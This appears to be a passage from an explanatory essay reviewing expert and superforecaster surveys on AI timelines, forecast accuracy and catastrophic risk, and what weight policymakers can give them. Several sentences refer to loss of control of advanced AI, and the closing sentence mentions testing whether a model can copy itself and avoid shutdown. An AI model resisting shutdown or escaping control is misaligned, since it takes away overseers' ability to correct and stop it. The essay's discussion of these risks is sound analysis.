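| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same, because people can't control advanced AI (no deadline) | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
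| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2050 | 2% |

The researchers' answers were inconsistent as a group. Those asked how likely AI is to cause extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5%, while others asked how likely this is to happen through loss of control of AI gave a median of 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap is a reason not to rely on either number.

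Answers also varied widely around the medians. On the general question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2%, which is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

As researchers' timelines shortened, their median estimate of the chance that HLMI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" stayed at 5% in all three surveys, and the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The median chance of an extremely good outcome has fallen from 20% to 10% since 2016. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

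The panel's most recent risk forecasts come from its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate estimates for a slow world, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, where it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% in the slow world and 5% in the rapid one, and by 2100 at 2% and 10%. The 2% in the table is not conditional on the speed of AI progress and comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

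The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the experts' two figures, as before, gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2035.

Some well-known researchers are far more worried than the typical respondent. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

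A survey from University College London seems at first to contradict all this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent saw them as roughly equal, and 9 percent saw more risks. The survey also included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The answers were mostly not about extinction, as Responsible AI UK suggests in its title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

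The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about things that are already happening. When Grace and colleagues asked about specific dangers, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other danger on the list. The London survey shows what researchers are thinking about, and its answers don't imply a low probability of extinction.

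Opinion may also have changed since these surveys. In 2023, 35 percent of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions were different, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

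### Would the people who didn't reply have said the same?

Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers don't worry much about these risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

AI Impacts has a good reply to part of this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few unconcerned people could have left when extinction came up. The strongest evidence is from people who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They probably didn't join the survey out of concern about AI, but their median estimate for the chance of extinction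 or disempowerment was also 5%.

This doesn't rule out some bias. On the general extinction question, 47 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among all the researchers contacted would be 23.5 ÷ (23.5 + 53), or about 31 percent. That would be a large error for a survey, but nearly a third of those contacted would still put the chance at 10 percent or more.

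The known biases don't all exaggerate the danger. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average, and those who did reply expected HLMI sooner and gave higher risks. AI Impacts reports that the London survey had a response rate of only 4 percent and excluded a fifth of the completed answers. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but a lower response rate leaves more room for bias.

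People who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same extinction question very differently. Their average answer, given before the event began, was 50.5%. The organizers attributed the gap partly to self-selection and partly to changes in the question and two more years of AI progress.

### What corrections does the record support?

If forecasts of one kind have usually been wrong in the same direction, a reader can adjust new ones in the opposite direction. If the errors go in both directions, or have only one or two causes, it is safer to keep the forecast and widen the range around it.

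| Kind of forecast | Usual error | Cases behind it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Too low | 9 scores: 6 forecasts too low, 2 close, 1 too high | Expect higher scores than a general panel does |
| Mathematics | Much too late | 4 milestones | Expect results earlier |
| Robotics | Too early for handling objects | 3 tasks from 2016: 2 late, 1 on time | Wider range |
| Deployment of physical technology | Too early | 18 industry forecasts about driverless cars and 2 climate technologies | Later dates for company promises, wider range for panels |
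| AI company revenue | Too low | 3 forecasts | Expect more, with a wide range |
| Employment | Job losses too high | 27 named occupations, plus radiologists | Discount dramatic totals, wider range |
| Catastrophe | Unknown | None | Wider range |

The counts make this record look stronger than it is, because many of the errors share a cause, such as the rapid improvement in language models.

### Test scores and mathematics

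Three of the nine scores come from the 2022 tournament, five from the AI Digest survey and one from LEAP. The median LEAP expert in late 2025 expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after that survey closed. But a reader pointed out that there were only 15 hard problems, so the model had solved five.

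The panel's forecast for METR's measure of time horizons on software tasks had a similar result. In April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours. The panel's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

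The public's median had already proved too low. The experts had expected an increase of 1.9 hours by December, and 1.6 of those hours came in less than three weeks. Because the question asks for the longest horizon reached by the end of the year, the experts' forecast can be at most 18 minutes too high unless METR revises the figure. Anthropic released newer models within about a month, so the final number will very probably be above all three medians.

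An upward correction is justified, but its size depends on the forecasters. The AI Digest respondents were roughly right about test scores in 2025, so raising their forecasts would have made some of them too high. For a general panel, a reader would do better to start from the recent trend and use the panel's median as a cautious lower estimate.

The errors were much larger for mathematics. Olympiad gold came at least five years earlier than forecast. The Putnam, publishable proofs (leaving aside the choice of theorems) and a Millennium Prize Problem came roughly 25 to 40 years earlier. Because all four errors were in the same direction, any date that a pre-2026 survey gives for a mathematical result is probably too late. Forecasters since then could take these results into account, so correcting their dates by the same amount would count the evidence twice.

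### Robotics, deployment and jobs

Three robotics tasks (laundry, LEGO and the running race) are too few to justify shifting the forecasts. Forecasters may also have already corrected themselves, since the predicted dates for most of the narrow tasks in the researcher survey moved later after 2016.

The record on deployment forecasts comes mostly from company leaders. An executive's new date for deploying a large fleet of machines is likely to slip, probably by years. Expert panels don't have the same incentives, and few of their deployment forecasts have come due. In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 percent in late 2024. To reach that, the share would have to slightly more than double every year. Waymo's paid rides grew faster than that for two years, then much more slowly in 2026,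 so the forecast could easily be too high or too low.

AI company revenue is also a kind of deployment, but the AI Digest respondents, the panel's superforecasters and the *AI 2027* scenario all underestimated it. The lesson from driverless cars doesn't apply to software, which can spread much faster. These errors are a reason to expect more revenue than a panel forecasts, but three forecasts about the same few companies are too little evidence to say with much confidence how much more.

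The job predictions that went wrong were mostly the dramatic ones. LEAP's forecast is far more restrained. Its median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2 percent by 2030, compared with 6.8 percent on the existing trend. It would be a mistake to adjust that forecast toward less harm because Frey and Osborne's 47 percent looked too alarming, since the panel's forecast was never that alarming.

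The panel's forecast for young workers shows why a wider range is still needed. People with a year of experience or less make up about 7 percent of new hires at the 15 top technology companies, down from 15 percent in 2023. The median expert expects the share to stay close to 7 percent through 2040. Predicting no change has worked well for employment, but this share has just halved in two years, so neither a recovery nor a further fall would be surprising.

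### Dates for AGI

Nobody can score an AGI forecast yet, so any correction has to be indirect. One argument for an earlier date is that forecasters keep moving their dates earlier, and anyone who expects to do so again next year should do it now. Besides the 13-year shift in the researcher survey, Grace and colleagues note that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

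But past revisions don't guarantee future ones. From 2016 to 2022 the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, and the date for full automation moved later. The panel's definition also requires AI to beat strong professionals in *every* non-physical occupation, so a few jobs that are hard to automate could delay it for years. Forecasts about radiology showed how easily outsiders overlook parts of a job.

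The errors on test scores and mathematics are still a good reason to suspect that the chance of AGI by 2039 is higher than the panel's implied 20%, but they don't provide a new median. Epoch AI found that the people in the AI Digest sample who expected human-level AI soonest didn't predict the 2025 test scores any better than the rest, so forecasters' accuracy on those scores can't be used to determine the date either.

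### Risk

No AI catastrophe of the kind these surveys ask about has happened, so nobody can say whether the estimates are too high or too low. A reader who thinks the panel underestimates AI progress can still make one limited correction by giving more weight to its estimates for a scenario in which AI advances rapidly.

The median expert puts the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 2% overall and 5% if progress is rapid. Someone who shares the panel's view of the danger but is certain that progress will be rapid would therefore estimate about 5%, though this is rough because the figures are medians. For 2030, the same correction raises the estimate from 0.3% to 1%. Faster progress alone can't raise the panel's estimates to 25% or 50%. That would require a different view of how dangerous advanced AI is, or of how well governments and companies would respond.

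Forecasts of how society will respond to AI deserve particular caution. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an admired scenario from 2021, and found that its technical forecasts held up but most of its political and cultural ones didn't. Nardo thinks politics and the economy will increasingly determine what happens with AI, which would make good technical forecasters less useful.

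### How much weight should policymakers give these numbers?

In the FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace writes that there is little reason to think the survey forecasts are highly reliable, but gives two reasons for paying attention to them. First, people have often said that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the survey disproves that even if its numbers are rough. Second, policymakers have to guess about the future, because a decision to hurry or regulate a technology depends on a guess about its benefits and harms. Grace would rather they use the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey also supports treating the forecasts as modest evidence, since he found some accuracy over a few years and warned against assuming it would last for decades.

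The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can estimate a risk from past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Extinction by AI has neither, so in their view the estimates are only intuitions stated as precise numbers. They add that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of an expert's intuition, because it owes them reasons they can examine.

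Other critics object to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes complaints that the wording of the extinction questions promotes the fear it is meant to measure, and that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labor rights.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the numbers. Nothing in the forecasting record shows that 5% is a better estimate than 0.5%, and the 10% median for loss of control shows that researchers' answers are inconsistent. But their argument doesn't answer Grace's first point, because a survey can show that concern is common among the people who build AI even if it doesn't measure the danger.

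The record supports relying on trends or models rather than opinions to predict test scores over the next year or two. For AGI, however, the models disagree more than the surveys do. Grace and colleagues list median dates from five approaches. One that compares the computing needed with that used by living brains gives 2052, one based on simulating a human brain gives 2064, two give dates after 2100, and one gives a date after 3000. These models also rely on opinion, because somebody has to judge what each one should measure.

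A scored panel such as LEAP is a better candidate to replace one-off surveys. Its members know that others will check their answers, and by 2030 its organizers will be able to compare the risk estimates of members who were right about AI progress with those of members who were wrong. That comparison may not settle much, because forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no relationship to their risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to publish catastrophe forecasts from a group of AI models, which it can update much more often than a survey. The models forecast well on ordinary questions, but they have no more past catastrophes to learn from than people do.

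Policymakers may not need to resolve the disagreement before they act. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, whatever that risk is, and society would accept the rule's burden to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 0.1%. Every median in the table of risk estimates is above that level, and so, barely, is the 0.12% estimate from the skeptics in the 2023 project on disagreements about AI. If the burden were ten times as large, the risk would have to be above 1%, and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament would support the rule but the superforecasters wouldn't.

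Cheap measures can therefore be reasonable across most of the range of expert opinion, provided they work and don't create other dangers. Whether expensive measures are reasonable depends on which experts are right, which can't be determined from the surveys. A government considering expensive measures would need evidence about the AI systems themselves, such as tests of whether a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown.
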